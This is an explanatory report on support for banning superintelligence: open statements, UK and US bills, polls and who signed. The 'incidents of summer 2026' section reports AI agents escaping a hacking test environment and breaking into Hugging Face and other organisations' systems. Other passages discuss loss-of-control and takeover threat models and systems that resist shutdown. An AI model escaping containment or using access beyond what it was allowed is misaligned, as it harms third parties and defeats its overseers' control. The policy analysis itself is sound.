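# Support for banning superintelligence among signatories, lawmakers and the public

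## What a ban on superintelligence means and what counts as supporting one

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, though several large AI companies are trying to, and a loose coalition of scientists, campaigners and legislators wants governments to ban it. In September 2026, legislators introduced bills to do so in the UK Parliament and the US Congress. Support for a ban is harder to judge than the many signatures, letters and polls suggest, because people use the word "ban" for several measures, and signing a statement is very different from backing a bill or answering a pollster.

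### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually expected to come before superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses AGI to mean systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt.

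Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. An AGI able to do AI research could help design a better successor, which would do the research faster, and so on with little or no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think it could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Their proposal would therefore stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

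The companies closest to building such systems are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Definitions of superintelligence vary, which matters once penalties depend on them. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the best-known call for a prohibition, defines it as outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Scher and colleagues say *all* tasks. A system that beat every human at mathematics, law and programming but failed at some ordinary chore might meet the institute's definition but not theirs. The UK bill instead uses a test of whether a system could override human authorities and so damage national security, regardless of how intelligent the system is,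 according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

### Why anyone proposes a ban

The proposals stem from a fear that people would lose control of such systems, and that human extinction could follow. Scher and colleagues start from the fact that an automated training process determines a current model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more. Nobody can read from those weights how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. If a system far more capable than people ended up with goals at odds with theirs, it might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The argument is that even a 10 percent chance of that is far more than societies accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

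Some prominent opponents of a halt accept that superintelligence is dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. He adds that authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first. Supporters of a halt and these opponents therefore disagree about whether developers can learn to make such systems safe while continuing to build them, and about whether a halt could hold everywhere. Scher and colleagues concede a good deal on the second point. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want an agreement that both countries lead and enforce.

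### The incidents of summer 2026

For years this argument was mostly about systems that did not exist. It gained a concrete case in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They then broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a later update, also covered by Mondaq, OpenAI said the models had used publicly exposed credentials on other services, four of them according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

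Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations' systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company.

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and the Anthropic and Meta models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic traced its breaches to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner that left internet access open, and Meta traced the problem to a misconfigured test. The incidents are good evidence that developers can fail to contain their current models, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Even so, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsors the US bill, gave the incidents at all three companies as the reason for it.

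### From regulation to permanent prohibition

A permanent ban is the strictest measure proposed. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence in the United States and would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk reports that a court could also dissolve an offending company, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

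A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scher and colleagues, who set out to show what such a ban would look like in practice, say it could last decades. Yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A count of signatures doesn't distinguish his position from that of someone who wants superintelligence never to exist.

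A ban also has to apply before superintelligence exists, so the drafts regulate things that inspectors can measure. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under this version of a ban, people could keep using such a model, but nobody could train another with that much computation. Supporters who picture a rule about a distant future machine may not have this limit in mind.

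A pause is a temporary stop, and it usually covers systems well short of superintelligence. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The Sanders–Casar bill pairs a pause with a permanent ban. Developers could not train or modify systems above roughly 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) also describes the bill as combining a ban, a pause and a new regulator, and a legislator might back it mainly for any one of the three. Critics can also object to any one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already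 in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

Pacing means slowing development or coordinating its speed without banning superintelligence itself. Binding regulation places legal duties on developers but doesn't necessarily slow development. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for this kind of regulation in September 2026, with heavier obligations for riskier systems, prohibitions on some uses and a single regulator. A narrower proposal, described in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, is an amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would let the state halt a runaway system as a last resort.

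A person can hold several of these positions at once. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, also sponsors the UK bill to prohibit superintelligence. But supporting one measure does not imply supporting another. Amodei, for example, wants legislation that makes risk assessments and outside testing compulsory. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he would block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Yet in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A pollster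 would therefore record him as supporting a slowdown by AI companies but opposing a pause.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide and that merely slowing its development would do nothing to prevent extinction. He also wants other AI development to continue, for defence and economic competitiveness.

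OpenAI's latest position is hard to classify. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could move as safeguards improved. The proposal resembles a conditional prohibition, but OpenAI addresses it to other developers as a shared industry standard and says in the same statement that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

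### Acts that may count as support

A signature on an open statement is the easiest form of support to count. Scher and colleagues put the number of people who have signed the Statement on Superintelligence in the tens of thousands, including members of the public. Signing took most of them a minute or two, but it can be a much greater risk for an employee of a frontier developer or a public figure whose reputation depends on the claim. All signatories commit to a single sentence that specifies no penalties or computing thresholds, and, as Russell's gloss shows, they keep some freedom to say what it means.

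A politician who endorses a bill publicly commits to a particular text, which party managers and opponents can find. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. A Labour member who signed that letter is now at odds with the leadership. The political risk is limited, though, because Sobel's is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member who is not a minister. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law and often serve to put pressure on the government, so its backers will probably never have to answer for how a ban worked out.

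Answering a poll takes little effort and commits the respondent to nothing. But unlike a petition, a poll with a properly drawn sample reaches people who would never have volunteered a view. The risk is that others may misinterpret the answers. In the US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 from 100, which would count people who want only regulation, and people with no opinion, as opponents of the race.

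An official position from a government or company is the rarest kind of support and could require the most sacrifice, because the body that adopts it has the power to act on it. Stating the position requires little sacrifice by itself. Anthropic went beyond stating its support for pacing when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay that Amodei called substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a law prevents it, a company can reverse such a decision at any time.

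### The organisations

Four organisations appear repeatedly in the evidence. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign for a ban, and the other two are relevant here because of a statement and polls.

- The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that dates from 2014, organised both the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence.
- ControlAI, a UK nonprofit that Miotti founded and runs, drafted Sobel's bill and has circulated a draft of its own in the US Congress.
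- The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which named no policy.
- The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, commissions opinion polls on how government should handle AI.

Some of the evidence of support comes from organizations that want a particular result. Their numbers may still be accurate, but the exact wording of a statement or poll question is worth reading before the percentage.

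### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause. |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk. |
| 22 October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional prohibition. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face (MeriTalk). |
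| 8 September 2026 | Alex Sobel introduces a bill in the UK Parliament to prohibit superintelligence (Miotti). |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for pacing in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Sam Altman and Elon Musk support him (LBC). |
| 15 September 2026 | Press reports say that over 70 MPs and peers back Sobel's bill and that the UK government rejects a ban (Stan). |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate and the House (The Standard). |
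| 13 November 2026 | Scheduled date for the second reading of Sobel's bill (Mondaq). |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI proposes movable limits on superintelligence (OpenAI); Amodei outlines legislation and delays Anthropic's next model (WPXI). |

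## How signed statements moved from a pause to a prohibition

Between March 2023 and October 2025, campaigners published four prominent statements about advanced AI and collected signatures from scientists, executives and public figures. The first was the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Two months later came the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the launch of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October. The terms of the four statements moved less steadily from a pause to a ban than their order suggests.

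| Statement | Action asked for | Addressed to | Systems covered | Duration | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not act quickly | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None stated, though labs and experts should write safety protocols in the meantime |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Nobody named | AI in general | None | None |
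| Red lines call, September 2025 | Agree on international red lines, with enforcement | Governments | Uses and behaviours of AI that the agreement would specify | Agreement by the end of 2026; no end date for the red lines | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit development | Nobody named, though a prohibition needs governments | Superintelligence | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

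The Future of Life Institute's website also dates the last statement to 22 September 2025 and its press release to 27 March 2026. O'Brien (2025) reported the launch for the Associated Press on 22 October 2025.

### A six-month halt

The pause letter was the most detailed of the three appeals for action on AI development. Its signatories wanted every lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter gave no method of verification. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked lawmakers for a long list of measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing resources and liability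 for harm.

The 2023 letter's main demand was for a pause of at least six months, but it also set an open-ended condition that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. It didn't specify who "we" were or how confident they had to be. Even so, the letter already included the idea that development should wait for evidence of safety.

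Max Tegmark, who helped lead the effort, later told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He wanted people to feel safe asking whether the industry should slow down, because many who were anxious about AI feared being called Luddites. He had in mind a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. He also told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". If he was right, appeals to individual companies had little chance of working, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors.

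Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He thought the main danger would come from AI smarter than people, and that a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing.

### Why the heads of the laboratories signed in May 2023

The 22-word extinction statement describes the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no measure to reduce that risk. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

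These men had an obvious reason not to sign the earlier letter. A chief executive who signed it would have been calling for a halt to his own company's next model, with no assurance that rivals would stop too. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the new 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced but left out the pause. Meyer suspected that it suited the executives because it made their technology sound powerful and put no limits on what they could do next.

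Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, gave a more charitable explanation to the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023) for *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, saying that a menu of 30 policies would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who took the danger seriously but disagreed about its form and the remedy. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Both explanations can be true, because leaving out policy helped Hendrycks assemble a broad group and also made it easy for the companies to sign.

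Roose reports that Altman and two colleagues had just proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Altman also supported licences for companies making the largest models. OpenAI could have kept building AI under either measure. The signatures are good evidence that the heads of three leading laboratories would publicly treat extinction as a serious risk, but they are not evidence of whether any of them would accept a ban.

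The change of text also lost some support. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, two of the best-known signatories of the pause letter, had not signed the extinction statement at its launch, and neither had anyone at Meta.

### Red lines without a list

The organisers of the 2025 call define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of scientists, had already encouraged governments to enforce such limits.

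The 2025 organisers' examples of possible red lines include letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. They say the campaign does not endorse any specific red line, and they leave the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats, so signatories have agreed that some things should be off limits but not which ones.

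The examples do not include superintelligence. The organisers kept the word "extinction" out of the call because they expected it to put off most heads of state. Several former presidents and prime ministers signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As in May 2023, a senior figure at a frontier developer could sign because the text did not commit his company to stopping anything in particular.

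### What the Statement on Superintelligence added

A month later the Future of Life Institute named superintelligence as what it wanted to forbid. The pause letter had covered the next generation of models, whatever their capabilities, while the new statement concerns a goal that companies had announced. A paragraph of context above the statement cites their aim of building superintelligence in the coming decade. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, Altman had said in September that it could arrive within five years.

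Tegmark told AFP that companies should not pursue that goal without a regulatory framework. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said people want AI tools for science and medicine, not the smarter-than-human replacements companies are racing to build. The institute also moved away from voluntary restraint. Its 2023 letter called for government action only as a fallback, whereas a prohibition depends on governments from the start.

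According to the context paragraph, the names were collected to create "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had used the same term in 2023. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that those others know it too. A politician who privately worries about superintelligence might speak up more readily after seeing who else has done so.

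### The two conditions

Under the statement, the ban on developing superintelligence would last until two conditions are met. Scientists would have to reach a broad consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the public would have to give it strong support, which the statement calls "buy-in".

Read literally, the words "will be done" mean that the scientific consensus has to cover what developers will actually do as well as what is technically possible. The ban would therefore remain if scientists agreed that someone could build a safe superintelligence but doubted that a company in a hurry would build it that way.

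The text doesn't specify who decides when a consensus exists, or whether scientists employed by AI companies count. A survey of researchers and a ruling by a regulator could give different results. Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He would have independent experts with no money at stake weigh the benefits against the harms, as the FDA does with medicines. That could work, but it isn't the same as a scientific consensus, since a panel can approve something that half the field thinks is dangerous.

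Ball argued that a ban could prevent researchers from ever meeting the condition. To learn whether a superintelligence is safe, he said, somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them in confinement. A ban that forbids this would prevent anyone from gathering the evidence, while an exemption for one approved group would give that group a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Tegmark had faced a similar question in 2023 and had pointed to biosafety laboratories, where researchers study dangerous viruses under strict government oversight. His example is a fair reply to the problem of testing, but it doesn't address the monopoly, because a laboratory that holds a virus gains much less power over others than one that controls a superintelligence.

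Public buy-in is even vaguer. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or whether to measure it by poll, election or referendum. Americans might approve of a system that most of the world opposes. Companies could also try to create the buy-in themselves. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed. Kokotajlo recalls hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it build the technology. The condition still adds something the first one can't, because people may object to a perfectly controllable superintelligence that would make their work worthless, and safety experts have no special authority to overrule them.

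The proposed ban is more accurately described as indefinite than as temporary, which is how CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* presents it. The statement allows the ban to be lifted but sets no end date, so nobody can tell when that would happen, or whether it would. The ban would continue by default, and anyone who wanted to lift it would have to show that both conditions held. Even then, the words "not lifted before" would allow governments to keep it.

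Ball told Kokotajlo and others that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Kokotajlo was surprised because he had thought those words were a concession to people like Ball.

### How far the demand escalated

The proposed restriction grew from six months to an indefinite period, but the pause letter would have had a more drastic immediate effect. It would have stopped work that laboratories were doing in March 2023, while the 2025 statement covers a kind of system that nobody had built. Mowshowitz argued that many of the 2025 statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that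 time. He considers the statement more prescriptive than the 2023 extinction statement but less so than the pause letter.

His estimate depends on a rule that applies only when superintelligence is close. The computing limits that Scher and colleagues propose would immediately halt much current work, and for far longer than six months. A legislator could cite the same sentence to support either policy.

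Tegmark's policy has changed less than the headlines have. In 2023 he wanted an FDA for AI. When Ball said in their debate that Tegmark was really describing a licensing regime for frontier AI systems, Tegmark agreed.

The signatories changed more. According to Roose, technologists and researchers led the pause letter, and few people from the leading laboratories signed it. The heads of those laboratories signed the extinction statement but not the October 2025 statement, whose signatories ranged from computer scientists to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the breadth of this new group as a sign that opinions were changing.

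That is plausible, but the signatures alone cannot establish it. Yudkowsky's refusal shows that some people already wanted more than a pause in March 2023, when no prominent letter called for it. A person could also reject the first letter and sign the later one without changing their mind. Mowshowitz, for example, declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed, but signed both the extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence. The pause letter also drew more than 30,000 signatures, so a large total was not new in 2025.

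### Whether 30 words can be a policy

Ball complains that the 2025 text leaves out everything that would make it hard to sign. A law would have to define superintelligence, and he expects any definition to cover systems that people would want. His example is an AI that has largely solved mathematics and beats everyone at programming and legal reasoning without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears. He guesses that such a system will exist by about 2030. He thinks that in practice lawmakers would allow the next model and forbid the one after it as too frightening. As Mowshowitz understands him, Ball also believes that enforcing the ban worldwide would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power.

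The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of values can come first, and that people can work out specific plans once they know how many others share the aim. Tegmark made a comparison with child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

In the debate, Tegmark went further and said the law doesn't need a definition at all. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, a rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would have been a poor response, he said, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. He argued that regulators do better to make every manufacturer measure side effects and show the results to independent experts. An AI company would likewise have to convince experts that it could keep a powerful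 system under control. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators check a plane's parts and its maker's procedures without demanding proof that it will never crash. Tegmark accepted this description but said the government still wants to know the average number of flight hours before a failure, and lets companies reach the required figure however they like.

Alexander and Tegmark make a good case for signing a short statement, but their replies are less helpful for counting supporters of a law. Tegmark's licensing regime would cover systems well short of superintelligence, including any that might teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Mowshowitz reads the 30-word statement as a narrow rule against actions with a substantial chance of creating superintelligence. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, also signed. He dislikes the idea of an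 FDA for AI, though he might accept one if nothing better were available. Tegmark, Mowshowitz and Labenz all support the statement but could easily vote differently on a bill.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the demand became one clause in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 33 principles also cover subjects such as monopolies, privacy and child protection. According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, a coalition of religious groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. In the same piece, Aguirre said it would serve as a "North Star" for a movement of ordinary Americans.

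The clause on superintelligence repeats the two conditions with a small change. Development should remain prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably", where the 2025 statement has "will be done". Taken literally, the new condition is easier to meet, because scientists would need to agree only that a safe method exists, whatever they thought of the companies that might use it. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

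Another clause is stricter than anything in the 2025 statement. It rules out AI systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It has no condition for lifting the ban, so a law based on it would stay in force even if scientists and the public were satisfied. Such a law could also restrict developers well before they came close to superintelligence, because the clause covers recursive self-improvement.

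More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have endorsed the declaration. One of the individuals is Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement as chief executive of the AI company Inflection. It is hard to tell how many endorsers care about the superintelligence clause. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American trade union federation, added a statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles and asking for stronger bargaining rights, training and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, but did not mention superintelligence.

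## Who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence launched on 22 October 2025 with several hundred prominent signatories, and thousands of members of the public signed it the same day. Journalists wrote mostly about the prominent signatories, but nearly all signatories are members of the public.

### The prominent names

Most of the names below come from Hardin's press release and from *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the end-of-month newsletter from the organiser, the Future of Life Institute.

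| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua University) |
| Nobel laureates | Hinton, Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Daron Acemoğlu, Beatrice Fihn |
| National security | Susan Rice (national security adviser to Barack Obama), Mike Mullen (chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama), Jon Wolfsthal (formerly of the National Security Council) |
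| American right | Steve Bannon (former White House chief strategist to Donald Trump), Glenn Beck (radio host) |
| Centre and left | Rice, Joe Crowley (former Democratic congressman), Mary Robinson (former president of Ireland) |
| Faith | Paolo Benanti (the Pope's adviser on AI), Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim (evangelical leaders) |
| Business | Steve Wozniak (co-founder of Apple), Richard Branson (founder of Virgin) |
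| Entertainers and royals | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan |

The press release reported five Nobel laureates among the signatories, and the newsletter reported eight. Of the five in the press release, only Hinton won his prize for work on AI. Wilczek and Mather are physicists, Acemoğlu is an economist, and Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 peace prize. Acemoğlu knows a great deal about automation, and Fihn knows a great deal about persuading governments to agree on a prohibition, but neither specializes in whether engineers could control a superintelligence.

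CBS News described including Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. The best-known Democrats, Rice and Crowley, come from the party's establishment. Seven former members of Congress from both parties had signed by the end of October, and SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) also counted three members of the European Parliament. Trade unions became prominent in the wider campaign in March 2026. That month, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside Bannon and Beck, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

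The business signatories are the least impressive group for a statement about AI. Wozniak and Branson founded famous companies, but neither runs a frontier AI developer. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign.

### The Chinese signatories

The Chinese signatories matter more than their number suggests, because opponents of a ban often argue that China would ignore it. Andrew Yao is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names him among the influential figures behind CnAISDA, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu and now directs an AI research institute at Tsinghua, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right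 Figures*.

Zhang had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Zhang alongside Xianyuan Zhan, also of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It does not list Yao, the most eminent of the four.

Zeng spoke about the 2025 statement to a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In the interview, published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to seek quick success. He also hoped that a superintelligence might develop its own empathy and altruism, so he seems to have envisioned one being built eventually. The interview doesn't mention whether he signed, so it isn't enough to count him as a signatory.

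None of this commits the Chinese government. Yao and Zhang have since signed a narrower text with Bengio and Russell, which Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes as a call for states to recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Chinese government could agree to that without accepting any limit on superintelligence.

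### How the count grew

Early reports differ on the number of initial signatories, probably because they counted at different hours. *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*, an AFP report in Diario Extra, gave more than 700, Asia Business Daily more than 800, and Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* more than 850. The total rose quickly once the public began signing, and Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon reported more than 29,000.

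| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, launch | More than 800 | Asia Business Daily |
| 22 October 2025, later that day | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| Late October 2025 | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |

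The statement's website has also shown an undated total of 71,390, which probably falls between the last two rows. That total included 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Almost half of the people in the June 2026 total signed within the first ten days, and the rest signed over the next seven months or more. A burst of news coverage explains this pattern better than a steady change in public opinion would. Some of the later growth may be due to advertising, since the institute began an $8 million campaign about AI in five American states in early 2026. The June figure predates the Hugging Face disclosure and the September bills, so it doesn't show whether those events persuaded anyone to sign.

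### Why they signed

Signatories who published comments gave quite different reasons for signing. Their comments are more informative than Tegmark's remark to the Financial Times that the signatories are united by their humanity, which doesn't explain much about why Bannon and Rice would sign the same sentence.

The most common concern is losing control. Fry objected to a power that people "could neither understand nor control". Wolfsthal, the former National Security Council official, wanted nobody to release such a technology until its developers and funders knew it could not escape human control. Mowshowitz quotes Tristan Harris, who campaigns against the harms of technology, as saying that neither the United States nor China wins by building something far smarter than itself that it can't control. Harris thought the two countries could agree on this because Xi Jinping had personally asked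 for his last meeting with Joe Biden to include a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command.

The religious signatories also objected on moral grounds. Moore, one of Trump's earliest supporters according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, called creating superintelligent machines both immoral and dangerous. Kim warned that a race without "morally informed parameters" could waste AI's potential to relieve suffering. Robinson made a similar argument in secular terms, citing human rights, dignity and justice.

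Gordon-Levitt accused the companies of wanting AI to imitate people, groom children and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". None of the signatories quoted in the press release mentioned employment, but the organisers gave it more emphasis. Economic obsolescence comes first in the list of concerns in the statement's preamble, and Tegmark told AFP that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job.

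Many signatories agree that people can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence. Fry, Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence unnecessary. Tegmark told AFP that a person can support more powerful tools, for example to cure cancer, and still oppose superintelligence. This distinction made the statement easy to sign, because nobody had to give up a product they already used. The musician will.i.am, who has embraced AI in his own work, could sign without contradicting himself.

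Some people also supported the statement despite objections to its wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have written a different statement, but he supported this one to avoid a quarrel over small differences.

### Where a draft law would divide them

Anyone drafting the ban would need to decide whether it could ever end. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and he thinks the conditions for doing so are systems that are incapable of harming people and a much stronger say for the public. Moore calls building superintelligence immoral and completely unnecessary, and a proof of safety wouldn't answer either objection. Both can support a conditional prohibition while its conditions are far from being met, but they might disagree sharply once scientists announced a consensus on safety. Tegmark told AFP that building such a system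 is unacceptable whether it is two years away or fifteen, which sounds more absolute than the statement he was promoting.

The scope of the law would be just as hard to settle. A law meant only to prevent a loss of control could permit a superintelligence that developers had shown to be controllable, even if it took over every office job in a country. A signatory who cared mainly about work or human dignity would need a broader ban. One signatory who commented on Mowshowitz's post wanted the ban to cover artificial general intelligence too, arguing that someone could turn it into superintelligence just by adding hardware. Gordon-Levitt's complaints about children and advertising concern products already on sale, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect.

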